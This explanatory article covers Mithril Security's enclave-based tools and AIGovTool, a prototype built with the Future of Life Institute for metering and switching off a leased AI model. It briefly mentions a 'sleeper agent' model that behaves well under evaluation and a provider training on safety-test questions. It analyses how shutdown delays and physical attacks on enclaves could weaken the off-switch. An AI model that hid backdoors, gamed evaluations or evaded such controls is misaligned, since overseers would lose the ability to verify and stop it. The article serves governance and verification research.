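# Mithril Security's AI governance prototypes and its work with the Future of Life Institute

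## The companies, the problem and the hardware

Mithril Security was a small software company in Paris that built open-source tools for running AI models inside tamper-resistant hardware. In 2023 and 2024 it worked with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, on two prototypes for AI governance. AIGovTool lets a model's owner meter its use and switch it off while it runs on someone else's machine. AICert produces a signed record of the data and code behind a fine-tuned model. Both rely on hardware features that chipmakers first designed for other purposes.

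Daniel Huynh (chief executive), Raphaël Millet (chief operating officer) and Mehdi Bessaa (chief technology officer) founded Mithril Security to protect private data, and the company began working on AI governance later. Huynh had studied privacy technologies as an intern at Microsoft in 2020. In the AI Time Journal interview *Building and Leading a Privacy-First Startup*, Huynh traced the idea to news that a large health company had leaked data through a compromised partner. Huynh thought a company should be able to use a supplier's service without letting the supplier see its data.

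Mithril Security was almost certainly founded in 2021. Millet gives that year in *Mithril Security Summer Update*, as does a promotional profile, HackerNoon's *Daniel Quoc Dung Huynh an Entrepreneur Advocating for Open-Source Privacy-Friendly AI*, which is the only source for the month, April. French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025), a newsletter that reported the company's sale to the AI startup H, gives 2022. But in *This Is Mithril Security*, the first post on the company's blog, which the company dates to 11 February 2022, Huynh wrote that the team had already grown from 2 people to 18 and had offices at Station F, a startup campus in Paris.

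The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates from 2014. According to its *Our mission* page, FLI aims to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks, and it regards current frontier AI development as unsafe and unaccountable. Volunteers ran it at first, but its *About us* page describes a full-time staff of more than 20, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking. Because FLI campaigns for rules on AI, it has an interest in whether anyone could enforce them, and Mithril Security already had working software for a closely related task.

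### What outsiders cannot check

An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through a body of data until the model performs well. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that adapts an existing model to a new task or style. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the computer combines a prompt with the weights to produce an answer.

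A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), written with Mithril Security, explains that even if a developer trains a model that meets every safety requirement, outsiders have no guarantee that the server runs that model. They also cannot detect a provider who serves a harmful one. An audit does not solve this problem, because the provider can switch models afterwards.

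The history of a model is just as hard to check. Aguirre and Millet point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a provider can hand over a false or partial list of training data, and that competition gives even honest developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a product. (Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of FLI.) Inspecting the weights does not help much, since nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well under evaluation and badly afterwards. A provider might also train a model on the questions in a safety test. An auditor with the full list of training data could look for both tricks.

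Even if a developer publishes its code and data, a sceptic may not be able to verify its honesty by repeating the training, because two runs with identical code and data can yield different weights. A sceptic who got different weights would still not know whether the developer had been honest, and would have paid for a second training run.

Mithril Security had a product to sell and FLI had a cause to advance, but researchers with no stake in either describe the gap in much the same way. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the rules for high-impact models rest on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. The question was still open in May 2026, when the research group FAR.AI held its *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*. The methods discussed there included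 model fingerprinting, an attempt to recognise a model from its behaviour, so FLI's flat statement that a swap is undetectable goes a little too far, although outsiders still lack proof.

The gap matters most for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the processing power ("compute") needed to train and run it. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to locate and count than data or ideas, and some rules already use a model's total training compute to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. Such rules depend on someone being able to check the figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about agreements between states. Critics of compute governance say that it is either unenforceable or enforceable only through intrusive surveillance. FLI presented its work with Mithril Security as an answer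 to these critics, in which the hardware produces the evidence and an inspector does not need to see the model or the data.

### Hashes

Most of that evidence consists of hashes. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first, so the hash of a set of weights can be used to identify exactly those weights.

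A hash alone does not prove which model a provider is running, because a dishonest provider can publish the hash of an approved model and run another. The hash has to come from something the provider does not control, which in Mithril Security's designs is either a processor or a dedicated security component.

### Secure enclaves

Encryption routinely protects data in storage and on the way across a network. But a program normally needs unencrypted data to process it, and whoever administers the machine can read that data from memory. Confidential computing refers to hardware techniques that prevent this. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), lets a program set aside part of its memory as a secure enclave. Code inside the enclave can read the rest of the program's memory, but code outside cannot read the enclave's, as explained in *Introduction to SGX* by Gramine, an open-source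 project for running ordinary software under SGX. The operating system cannot read the enclave's memory either. The only parts of the machine a user has to trust are the processor and the software inside the enclave.

Isolation is of little use to remote users who cannot tell what is inside the enclave. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, by Anati, Gueron and other Intel engineers, describes how the processor identifies an enclave. While loading the enclave, the processor logs each memory page's contents, position and security settings. The SHA-256 hash of that log is the enclave's measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE. The processor fixes this value before any enclave code runs, and software cannot alter it afterwards. Any change to the code, or even to the order of the pages, produces a different value.

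The enclave then has to get its measurement to the remote user in a form that the machine's owner cannot forge. This is attestation, and it goes in stages:

1. The user sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
2. The enclave asks the processor for a report, which contains the measurement and a 256-bit field that the enclave may fill as it likes. Only another enclave on the same machine can check this report.
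3. A special Quoting Enclave checks it and signs it with a key that belongs to that particular device. The signed version is the quote.
4. The user verifies the signature against certificates that lead back to Intel, and compares the measurement with the expected one.

A valid quote shows that the enclave runs on genuine, up-to-date Intel hardware and started in the expected state. It does not show that the program is well written, and code with a security hole will still have a valid quote. The user also needs an independent reason to accept the expected measurement, such as having read the source code and compiled it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets TPM standards, likewise says that software hashes are meaningful only when tied to an audit or to published code.

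A quote alone would not stop the machine's owner from running the correct enclave, collecting a genuine quote from it, passing the quote on to the user, and then receiving the user's data with a different program. Attested TLS prevents this. TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, and its certificates normally establish who owns the website at the other end. In the attested version, the enclave generates an encryption key pair internally and puts a hash of the public key into the free field of the report, so the quote covers the key as well as the code. The user encrypts data with that public key. Only the measured program holds the private key, so the machine's owner can only relay the encrypted traffic.

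Around 2022 Intel withdrew SGX from personal computers and moved it to server processors, where enclaves can be far larger but have weaker protection against an attacker who tampers with the memory hardware directly. SGX also covers the central processor but not graphics chips (GPUs), on which nearly all large models run. Millet conceded that this made SGX "quite unrealistic" for large language models.

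### Trusted Platform Modules

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component on most server motherboards. Customers who rent a virtual machine usually get a virtual one, a vTPM, from the cloud provider. A TPM records what the machine has loaded and signs that record on request, but it does not run the user's program.

The record begins when the machine starts. In a measured boot, the first piece of firmware hashes the next component before handing control to it and sends the hash to the TPM. That component does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. The TPM stores the results in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, by the rule

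PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means writing one value after the other. The registers that record the boot start from a fixed value and return to it only when the machine restarts. A single short value thus depends on every component in the sequence and on their order.

In a toy version, all values have two digits, and H joins its two inputs into a four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. The machine loads firmware, then a boot loader, then the kernel (the core of the operating system). Suppose an attacker changes only the boot loader file, so that its measurement goes from 27 to 90.

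| Step | Measurement, original | PCR, original | Measurement, altered | PCR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 27 | 53 | 90 | 19 |
| Kernel | 68 | 33 | 68 | 28 |

In the original sequence, the boot loader step turns 4127 into 53, and the kernel step turns 5368 into 33. In the altered sequence, the register holds 19 before the kernel step, so the same kernel gives 1968, which becomes 28. A verifier who expects 33 rejects the machine. Sending a false measurement for the kernel would not help the altered boot loader, because the firmware recorded the boot loader's own hash before it ran.

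In the toy version, the attacker could repair the register afterwards by extending it once more with 46, which gives 2846 and a remainder of 33 again. With SHA-256, finding such a value would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. The scheme's security depends on that difficulty and on the first piece of firmware, which nothing earlier has measured. If that code records false measurements, no later entry can be trusted. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

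To check a machine remotely, a verifier asks its TPM for a quote. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the quote as containing the PCR values and a signature from an Attestation Key, which is linked to a tamper-proof Endorsement Key in the TPM. The verifier compares the values with known good ones. This process does not stop a machine with altered software from starting up. The TPM records the change, and the verifier is responsible for withholding whatever the machine was supposed to receive.

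An enclave hides and identifies one program, but its quote doesn't cover the rest of the machine. A TPM can identify the whole software stack, including the software that drives a GPU, but it doesn't hide any data by itself. Even when the TPM quote is correct, the machine's administrator can read the data in memory unless the measured software was built to lock administrators out. AICert, which relies on a TPM, has this gap, and Millet lists the lack of protection for input data among its limitations.

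## BlindAI: private inference inside an Intel enclave

BlindAI was Mithril Security's first product, and the company later built AIGovTool on top of it. It runs an AI model inside an SGX enclave, so a customer can send data to a model on someone else's machine without the machine's owner seeing the data. In *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, Huynh gave the example of a voice assistant. Without BlindAI, the AI company, the cloud provider or a dishonest employee could listen to the assistant's recordings.

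Mithril Security created BlindAI's public repository in February 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The company eventually offered BlindAI in two forms. BlindAI API let developers send recordings to Whisper, a speech-recognition model that the company hosted. Developers could also use BlindAI Core to run the server themselves and load their own models. The API used Core internally, according to Mithril Security's *How is BlindAI structured?*

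### How a query works

The software consists of a server that runs in the enclave and a client, a Python library on the user's computer. The company wrote the server in Rust, a language designed to prevent many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. It chose tract, another Rust program, to run the models. Tract's small codebase limits how much code people must trust inside the enclave. It reads models in ONNX, an open file format, and developers can convert models from the common training frameworks to ONNX.

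A session goes as follows, according to Mithril Security's *Secure Enclaves* and the company's code documentation:

1. When Mithril Security builds the server, it writes the enclave's measurement and settings into a file called a manifest, and it ships a copy of that file with the Python client.
2. An operator starts the server on a machine with SGX. The enclave generates its TLS key pair.
3. The client contacts the server on a port that it does not yet trust. It receives the enclave's quote, the certificates that lead back to Intel and the enclave's TLS certificate.
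4. The client checks the certificates and compares the quote with its manifest. It also checks that the enclave is not in debug mode, in which outsiders can inspect an enclave's memory. If a check fails, the client reports an error and sends no data.
5. If the checks succeed, the client opens a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The model's owner uploads an ONNX file over such a connection and receives an identifier for the model.
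7. A user sends data along with that identifier. Tract runs the model on the data inside the enclave, and the answer returns over the same encrypted connection.

The host relays the traffic but can read neither the model nor the data. In the company's standard demonstration, an AI firm uploads COVID-Net, a model for detecting signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A client then sends an X-ray from an infected patient and gets back a probability of 0.89. The firm never sees the X-ray, and it can delete the model from the server when the collaboration ends.

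### Trusting the code and not the vendor

An SGX client can decide whether to accept an enclave by checking either MRSIGNER, which identifies the vendor whose key signed the enclave, or MRENCLAVE, the measurement of its exact code. BlindAI's client checks MRENCLAVE. If it relied on MRSIGNER instead, it would accept anything Mithril Security had signed, including a later version that secretly copied users' data to the company. Mithril Security rejects that policy in its *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* because users would have to trust all of its software blindly. The company still signs the enclave, but with a dummy key that doesn't affect the client's decision.

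The strict policy makes updates harder. Every new release has a new measurement, and a client accepts only the version in its manifest, so an operator who updates the server has to make sure that users update their clients too.

The policy also means that users have to trust the manifest. The server's code is public, and Mithril Security invites users on its package page, *BlindAI*, to compile it and reproduce the hash themselves. Few will, and a user who installs the ready-made client still takes the expected value from the company. The company also warns in *How does BlindAI protect your data?* that an attacker who can alter the manifest on the user's computer can defeat the check.

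### Models, speed and limits

Huynh chose enclaves over purely cryptographic methods for their speed. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer process data that stays encrypted throughout, but Huynh put such methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary computation. For BlindAI, the launch post gives three inference times, all on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8370C server processor:

| Model | Task | Time |
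|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Judging the sentiment of a text | 28 ms |
| Facenet | Recognising faces | 47 ms |
| Wav2vec2 | Transcribing speech | 617 ms |

These are usable speeds, but they don't show how much the enclave slows the models down, because Huynh gave neither the size of the inputs nor the times for the same models without an enclave. The package page gives a slowdown of up to 30–40% for complex models and a negligible one for some simple models, and says benchmark scripts will come later. It lists five more models, including COVID-Net and the object detector YoloV5, without times. The figures also come from an early version of the server. Huynh's team first built it with a toolkit from the Apache Teaclave project, but by early 2023 the team was using one from the company Fortanix.

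A tutorial on Microsoft Tech Community shows how much work a developer had to do. The reader rents an SGX machine from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, converts Wav2vec2 to ONNX and has it transcribe a recording of the words "hello world". Because the server runs only ONNX files, the tutorial adds a layer to the model for a processing step that would normally run after the model. Its sample code connects in simulation mode, which Mithril Security provided for testing. This mode gives no hardware protection, so the example demonstrates only the workflow.

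Large language models were too slow to run in BlindAI because they perform billions of multiplications for every fragment of a word, and SGX protects work on the CPU but not on the faster GPUs that providers use. Memory was not the obstacle. Recent Intel server chips could protect up to 1 terabyte of code and data, and the company concluded on the package page that even the biggest models could run confidentially. It hosted a demonstration with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. OpenChatKit, the only chatbot that the company listed for BlindAI, ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves instead of SGX. Nitro separates the enclave from the customer's own machine, but the user has to trust Amazon.

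In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh later named the lack of GPU support and the dependence on ONNX as the two things that had limited BlindAI's impact. The company had already tried other products by then. BastionLab let outside analysts query a dataset remotely under rules set by its owner, such as a minimum of 10 people behind every result. Huynh's *Introducing BastionLab* presented it as a tool for hospitals and other owners of sensitive data. BlindBox, which Huynh described in *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs*, wrapped almost any packaged application in a protected environment on AMD processors. In the same post, Huynh called BlindAI hard to develop, hard to maintain and "not fast enough".

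BlindAI also had limits that faster hardware would not have removed. Mithril Security's *Threat model* lists possible attacks and scores each by impact and likelihood. The two highest scores, 15 out of a possible 25, go to an unknown flaw in a software component or in SGX itself, and to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The company left out attacks that need physical access to the machine. It included membership inference, in which someone studies a model's answers to work out what data it was trained on, and admitted that it had no defence in place. An enclave cannot prevent this by itself, because the attacker needs only the answers that the system is supposed to give.

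### The Quarkslab audit

Mithril Security hired the cybersecurity firm Quarkslab to look for weaknesses in BlindAI. Quarkslab had already reviewed well-known security software such as OpenSSL and VeraCrypt, and had published research on the internals of SGX. The audit lasted 40 days between January and March 2023 and covered version 0.0.2 of the code that became BlindAI Core. The software was still at an early stage of development, as Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 16 January 2023.

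Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), who wrote Quarkslab's public summary, describe three stages. The auditors studied known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model and a test plan for BlindAI, and then tested the server. The client was out of scope. So were BlindAI API and the Nitro version, according to Mithril Security. The auditors reported one vulnerability of low severity and seven weaknesses that they classed as informational:

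| Severity | Quarkslab's finding | Mithril Security's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An attacker can fill the server's memory by uploading many models, and so stop the service | Moved uploads to a separate port, intended for administrators only |
| Informational | The enclave has no signature | Signs it with a dummy key from version 0.0.5 |
| Informational | Rouille, a web-server library in the enclave, seems to have some issues | Keeps it, because it is small and easier to check |
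| Informational | The code does not handle errors properly | Expects this to improve as the beta version matures |
| Informational | Some functions can crash where they should handle an error | Gives the same answer |
| Informational | The server always uses zero as its nonce (a number meant for one use) when requesting a quote | Keeps the zero and explains it in a code comment |
| Informational | The client uses rapidjson, a library with a poor reputation for dealing with security issues | Is considering a rewrite of the client's verification code |
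| Informational | The data format CBOR depends on a library that its author has abandoned | Maintains its own copy |

Goudarzi and colleagues reported finding "nothing critical or exploitable" and advised the company to harden the client, which attackers could easily use as a way in.

Mithril Security acknowledged that its fix for the low-severity finding was only partial. Ordinary users could no longer upload models, but the server still could not move data to disk when memory ran short, and other attacks could still overload it. The company argued that availability lies outside SGX's threat model. This is correct, because no enclave can stop the machine's owner from turning the machine off. SGX guarantees only that the owner cannot read what is inside the enclave or alter it unnoticed. The company also saw some benefit in the missing feature, since an enclave that writes nothing to disk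 leaves nothing behind when it stops.

Mithril Security's defence of rouille, a small web-server library, is more debatable. Programmers normally write web-server software on the assumption that they can trust the operating system, but in SGX the operating system may be the attacker. It can feed the enclave false replies, and it controls when each part of the program runs, so it can trigger timing bugs that an outsider could hardly ever exploit. Mithril Security therefore preferred rouille, which its engineers could read, to a popular library that was impractical for them to read. It acknowledged that rouille had seen less use and probably contained bugs that the popular library did not.

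The zero nonce matters less than it might seem. It belongs to an exchange between BlindAI and the Quoting Enclave on the same machine, and is separate from any random challenge a remote user might send. Citing a comment in Intel's code, Mithril Security said a proper nonce would help the server notice a fake Quoting Enclave sooner. The client would reject the fake anyway, because a fake enclave could not produce a valid signature.

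Rapidjson is the only item in the table that concerns the client. It came with Intel's official library for checking quotes, which the company was considering replacing with one written in Rust, but users who already trust Intel might prefer Intel's code to a startup's.

### What the company made of the audit

Mithril Security published the full audit report along with its replies, and its first descriptions of the audit were accurate. In *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, Lauverjat reported "no major issues or vulnerabilities" and specified that the auditors had found nothing that could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. By 2024 these qualifications were gone, and Millet wrote that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review confirmed BlindAI's security.

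Millet's first statement is false, since Quarkslab reported a vulnerability and the company had responded to it in writing. The error is minor, because the flaw could interrupt the service but not expose anyone's data. The second statement is more misleading, because Quarkslab did not audit the client, which checks whether an enclave can be trusted with the user's data. A flawed client could accept a fake enclave, and even a flawless server would not protect the data in that case.

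Mithril Security also cited the audit in support of later products. *Welcome to BlindBox!* gives it as a reason to trust BlindBox, while acknowledging that BlindBox differs from BlindAI. *How we protect user data*, part of the documentation for BlindLlama, the successor that runs on GPUs, also mentions the audit. For these products the audit is at most a sign of the team's general competence, since both rely on different hardware protections from BlindAI.

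AIGovTool has a stronger connection to the audit because it reuses BlindAI. When the Future of Life Institute announced the prototype in November 2023, it described BlindAI as "audited by Quarkslab", and Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* calls it "previously audited". Both descriptions of BlindAI are accurate, but Quarkslab cannot have examined AIGovTool itself, because Ecosyste.ms dates the prototype's repository to 25 July 2023, about four months after the audit ended.

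The audit is some evidence that AIGovTool protects whatever is inside the enclave from software attacks, to the extent that AIGovTool kept the audited server code. It provides no evidence about the parts Mithril Security added to make AIGovTool a governance tool: a server for the model's owner, a check on the user's remaining quota before each query, and an off-switch. A mistake in the quota check could give a user unlimited queries even if the enclave worked. The owner's server also verifies the enclave before sending the weights, which is the client's role in BlindAI, and Quarkslab audited neither that server nor the BlindAI client.

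The two systems also have different threat models. BlindAI's assumes that whoever supplies the model and the data is trustworthy, and it excludes attackers with physical access to the machine. In AIGovTool, the untrusted party is the borrower, who runs the machine and whose users send the queries.

Mithril Security's main defence against newly discovered flaws was to install updates as soon as they came out, but it said in its announcement of AIGovTool that it no longer maintained BlindAI. By May 2024 the project's front page carried a warning not to use it for sensitive data.

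## AIGovTool: lending a model while keeping control of it

Mithril Security built BlindAI to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, using a secure enclave. AIGovTool uses the same kind of enclave to protect a model from the customer who runs it, and adds a usage limit and an off-switch. FLI announced the prototype on 30 November 2023 as its first joint project with the company. The code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence.

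Both organisations connected the project to rules that governments were then drawing up. FLI cited the White House's executive order on AI, and Mithril Security cited the EU's AI Act, though neither named a specific rule that AIGovTool would enforce.

### The leasing scenario

The prototype assumes that an AI custodian owns a powerful model and that a borrower wants to run it on its own machines. The custodian is willing to let the borrower use the model but does not trust it with the weights. There is also an end user, who sends the queries and may well work for the borrower. The custodian wants three guarantees:

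- the borrower cannot get direct access to the weights;
- the custodian receives trustworthy reports of how much computing the model is doing;
- the custodian has an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

A custodian can get these guarantees without special hardware by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access over the internet. It holds the weights, counts the queries and can close an account at any time. But its customers then have to send it their data, which a hospital or a government may be unwilling to do. If the custodian delivers the model instead, the data can stay with the borrower, but FLI calls it trivial for the borrower to extract the weights without the custodian noticing. The custodian could not meter an extracted copy or switch it off, so the second and third guarantees depend on the first.

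In FLI's example, the United States leases its advanced models to allied countries, and the hardware protects both the American intellectual property and the ally's data. FLI describes this in one sentence and does not discuss when the United States might use the off-switch. In a testimonial on Mithril Security's *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI*, Anthony Aguirre of FLI expressed the broader hope that hardware might protect users' privacy, developers' intellectual property and the public interest at the same time.

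Mithril Security's website presents AIGovTool as a way for AI providers to "lend" models to customers who run them on their own premises. The company already had at least one client with that need, Auxlia, which makes software for detecting dangerous objects at airports. Auxlia's chief technology officer, Louis Combaldieu, credited Mithril Security's enclaves with protecting its model on customers' sites. He did not mention AIGovTool, metering or an off-switch, so his testimonial is evidence of demand only for hidden weights. Millet later called the approach a form of "AIDRM", after digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what buyers can do with films and e-books.

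Larger companies now work on the same problem. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which a machine's administrators should not be able to see a model's weights, its keys or its unencrypted memory. End users can submit inputs but cannot access the model's internals.

### How the model gets into the enclave

AIGovTool consists of three programs. The custodian runs a server to upload the model, monitor its use and switch it off. The borrower runs the enclave server, which holds the model, and the end user sends queries through a client.

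In step 1, the custodian ships the enclave server to the borrower. The enclave server is a program that the borrower installs on a machine with SGX, although the company's post sometimes reads as though the custodian ships a processor as well. In step 2, the custodian starts its own server and sets a budget, the number of requests the end user may initially make. The custodian's server then waits for the enclave to contact it.

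The enclave starts in step 3 without a model, so a borrower who takes the delivered software apart will find no weights in it. The enclave connects to the custodian's server and sends evidence for attestation. The server confirms that the enclave contains the expected code, including the code that enforces the budget, and that the processor isolates the enclave's memory.

The connection uses attested TLS, so the custodian's server and the enclave share an encryption key that the borrower cannot extract. In step 4, the custodian sends the model over this connection.

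Because the enclave starts empty, the custodian probably has some control over restarts too. BlindAI's enclave writes nothing to disk, so it loses the model when it stops. If AIGovTool kept that behaviour, a borrower who restarts the machine has to go through attestation and request the model again, and the custodian can refuse.

### Queries, budgets and the off-switch

The end user sends a query in step 5. In step 6, the enclave checks that the user is within budget, runs the model and returns the result. If the budget has run out, the enclave requests a larger one from the custodian's server in step 7, and the custodian approves or denies the request in step 8. Step 9 is an off-switch: the custodian can shut down its own server at any time, which makes further queries to the enclave fail.

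In AIGovTool, the enclave needs the custodian's permission to keep working, so the custodian can switch it off by withholding permission. The borrower controls the network connection and could easily block a shutdown command, but blocking the connection also stops the enclave from receiving permission. To remove the off-switch, the borrower would have to change the enclave's code, and the changed enclave would fail attestation and never receive the model.

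Denying a larger budget is a milder measure than using the off-switch, because it affects one user who has run out of queries, while a shutdown affects everyone who relies on that server.

Mithril Security demonstrated the usage limit and the off-switch by running COVID-Net, the X-ray model from its BlindAI guide, in an enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon server processor. The demonstration first shows a user reaching the limit, then shows the enclave rejecting a request because the custodian has shut down its server. The company also published instructions for repeating the test on rented Azure virtual machines with SGX.

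COVID-Net is far smaller than the models FLI had in mind for allied governments, and FLI described the prototype as "not necessarily deployable as is". But COVID-Net suits a budget that counts requests. In Mithril Security's guide, the model takes one image at a time, cropped and resized to 480 by 480 pixels, so every query needs about the same amount of computation. For a chatbot, the number of requests would be a much poorer measure of computation, since a long document takes far more computation to process than a short question.

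### A budget of three queries

Suppose a startup lends COVID-Net to a hospital and sets a budget of three queries. The startup is the custodian. The hospital's IT department runs the machine and is the borrower, and a doctor at the hospital is the end user.

The table shows what each of them sees. It has two columns for the startup because Mithril Security describes the budget check in two ways. According to one passage, the enclave checks with the custodian's server before every inference. In the nine-step workflow, the enclave contacts the custodian about the budget only when the user has run out, which suggests that it keeps its own count. The first two scores come from the BlindAI guide's examples of an infected and an uninfected patient, and the other two are invented.

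| Event | Doctor | IT department | Startup, if the enclave checks every time | Startup, if the enclave keeps its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave starts | Nothing | A running enclave with no model | A valid quote | A valid quote |
| Startup sends model | Nothing | Encrypted traffic | 3 queries left | 3 queries granted |
| Query 1 | Probability 0.89 | Encrypted traffic | 2 left | Nothing |
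| Query 2 | Probability 0.30 | Encrypted traffic | 1 left | Nothing |
| Query 3 | Probability 0.12 | Encrypted traffic | 0 left | Nothing |
| Query 4, first attempt | No result | Encrypted traffic | Request for a larger budget | Request for a larger budget |
| Startup grants 3 more, and the doctor repeats query 4 | Probability 0.55 | Encrypted traffic | 2 left | 3 more granted |

The IT department can tell from the traffic that the doctor is using the model and can probably count the queries, but it cannot read the weights. The startup receives neither the X-rays nor the results, because the enclave sends results only to the end user. To confirm this, the hospital has to check the published code and check that the enclave on its machine was built from it. Watching the network would not be enough, because the enclave's messages to the startup are also encrypted.

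The two versions of the budget check also give the startup different information about usage. If the enclave checks every time, the startup has a running total and knows when each query took place. If the enclave keeps its own count, the startup learns that the first three queries have been used only when the doctor attempts a fourth. Until then, it couldn't tell a doctor who had stopped after two queries from one who had never used the model.

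### How fast the off-switch acts

The difference matters more for the off-switch. Suppose the startup shuts down its server just after query 4, when the doctor has two queries left. If the enclave checks with the server every time, query 5 fails. If the enclave keeps its own count, queries 5 and 6 still succeed, and query 7 fails.

If the custodian's server checks every query, only queries it has already approved can still succeed after a shutdown, but if the enclave keeps the count, the user can use whatever is left of the budget. Two extra X-rays would hardly matter, but a custodian of a heavily used model would presumably grant much larger budgets. A user who had just received 100,000 queries and used 2,000 a day could continue for 50 days after the shutdown. The workflow also doesn't mention an expiry date for the budget, so a user could save the remaining queries for as long as the enclave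 kept running.

A custodian could reduce the delay by granting fewer queries at a time. If each grant covers only one query, the two designs are practically the same.

Checking every query delays each answer while a message travels to the custodian and back. It also stops the service whenever the custodian's server crashes or the connection fails, because the enclave gets no reply, just as it gets none after a deliberate shutdown. In FLI's example, an ally that came to depend on a leased model could lose access at any moment, either because the United States shut it off or because an American server failed. A count inside the enclave would let the ally work through short interruptions, but a shutdown would not take full effect until the budget ran out.

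The rest of the post suggests per-query checks. Mithril Security writes that the custodian can block all future use "with immediate effect", and that any further queries fail once the custodian's server is down. Neither statement would be true if the enclave kept using a budget it already had. Both could also be true if the enclave kept its own count and constantly monitored its connection to the custodian, but the post describes no such monitoring. The workflow is also compatible with per-query checks. Step 6 does not specify where the enclave looks up the budget, so the enclave could be consulting the custodian's server each time, and step 7 could be a separate request to raise the limit.

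This makes per-query checks the more likely design, but the post's wording is ambiguous. The off-switch demonstration would be good evidence for them if the user still had queries left when the server went down, but the company doesn't say whether that was the case. A custodian who planned to rely on the switch would need to check the code and test the switch while the user still had queries left.

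*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into every AI chip. The blocks check that a licence to use the chip is authentic, and random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. As with AIGovTool, the controlling party stops the system by withholding permission, and must choose how much use each permission covers, which determines how long the system takes to stop. But Petrie's switch would control the chip, whatever model it was running, and would require manufacturers to add new circuits, whereas AIGovTool controls a single model and runs on processors that were already on sale.

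Mithril Security planned to give custodians finer control. In a mid-2024 update, Millet listed rate limiting among AIGovTool's functions, although the 2023 workflow mentions only a limit on the total number of requests. A rate limit would stop a borrower from quickly using up a large number of remaining requests after a shutdown, but it would not reduce how many remained. For 2025, the company planned to add a switch that would slow a model down without stopping it, and to let several parties own a model together. It also intended to support GPUs by the end of 2024, since AIGovTool was still a proof of concept that ran only on SGX.

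## How far AIGovTool's guarantees hold

The Future of Life Institute gave two reasons why AIGovTool might not be ready for use. The prototype ran on Intel CPUs, which limited its performance, and certain hardware attacks, which the institute did not name, still needed mitigation. Mithril Security's post about the project has no such warning, and both organisations wrote that the custodian would have hardware guarantees for the weights.

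There is little sign that anyone worked on either problem afterwards. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the public repository, in April 2025, the newest code was from 30 November 2023, the day of the announcement. The repository did not include the GPU support that Millet had planned for the end of 2024.

Slow processors restrict which models a custodian can lease, but they don't weaken the guarantees. Hardware attacks do.

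### Hidden weights

SGX protects the weights well against ordinary access, whether by the borrower's administrators or by an intruder who breaks into the borrower's network.

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX's isolation, a history that Ansari (2026) calls cautionary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. An unmaintained prototype gets no fixes for newly discovered flaws.

AIGovTool's guarantees are harder to maintain when the operator physically possesses the server. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports research showing that physical access to a server can undermine the enclaves of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the usual account of enclaves, describing a system in which the computer's operator and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the guarantees, but an operator with the right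 skills may not need the chipmaker's help.

Designers of cloud systems generally handle this by trusting whoever houses the machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of servers, trusts the company that racks and cables the hardware, but not that company's system administrators. In AIGovTool's scenario, however, the untrusted borrower houses the machine. Mithril Security's test instructions use rented Azure machines in Microsoft's data centres, so anyone who follows them can test the metering and the off-switch, but not the protection of a server in the borrower's own building.

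Intel does not claim to cover this case. Intel (2026), in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, sets out what its server processors protect, starting with the Xeon generation that AIGovTool used:

| Property of the enclave's memory | Against software attacks | Against physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside can read it | Yes | Partly |
| Nobody can change it unnoticed | Yes | No, or partly in a stricter mode |
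| Nobody can put old contents back | Yes | No |

The second and third rows matter for the budget and the off-switch, which work only if the enclave's code and data stay as the custodian intended. The weakness comes from a commercial choice. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave technology has moved towards very low overhead by sacrificing resistance to physical attack.

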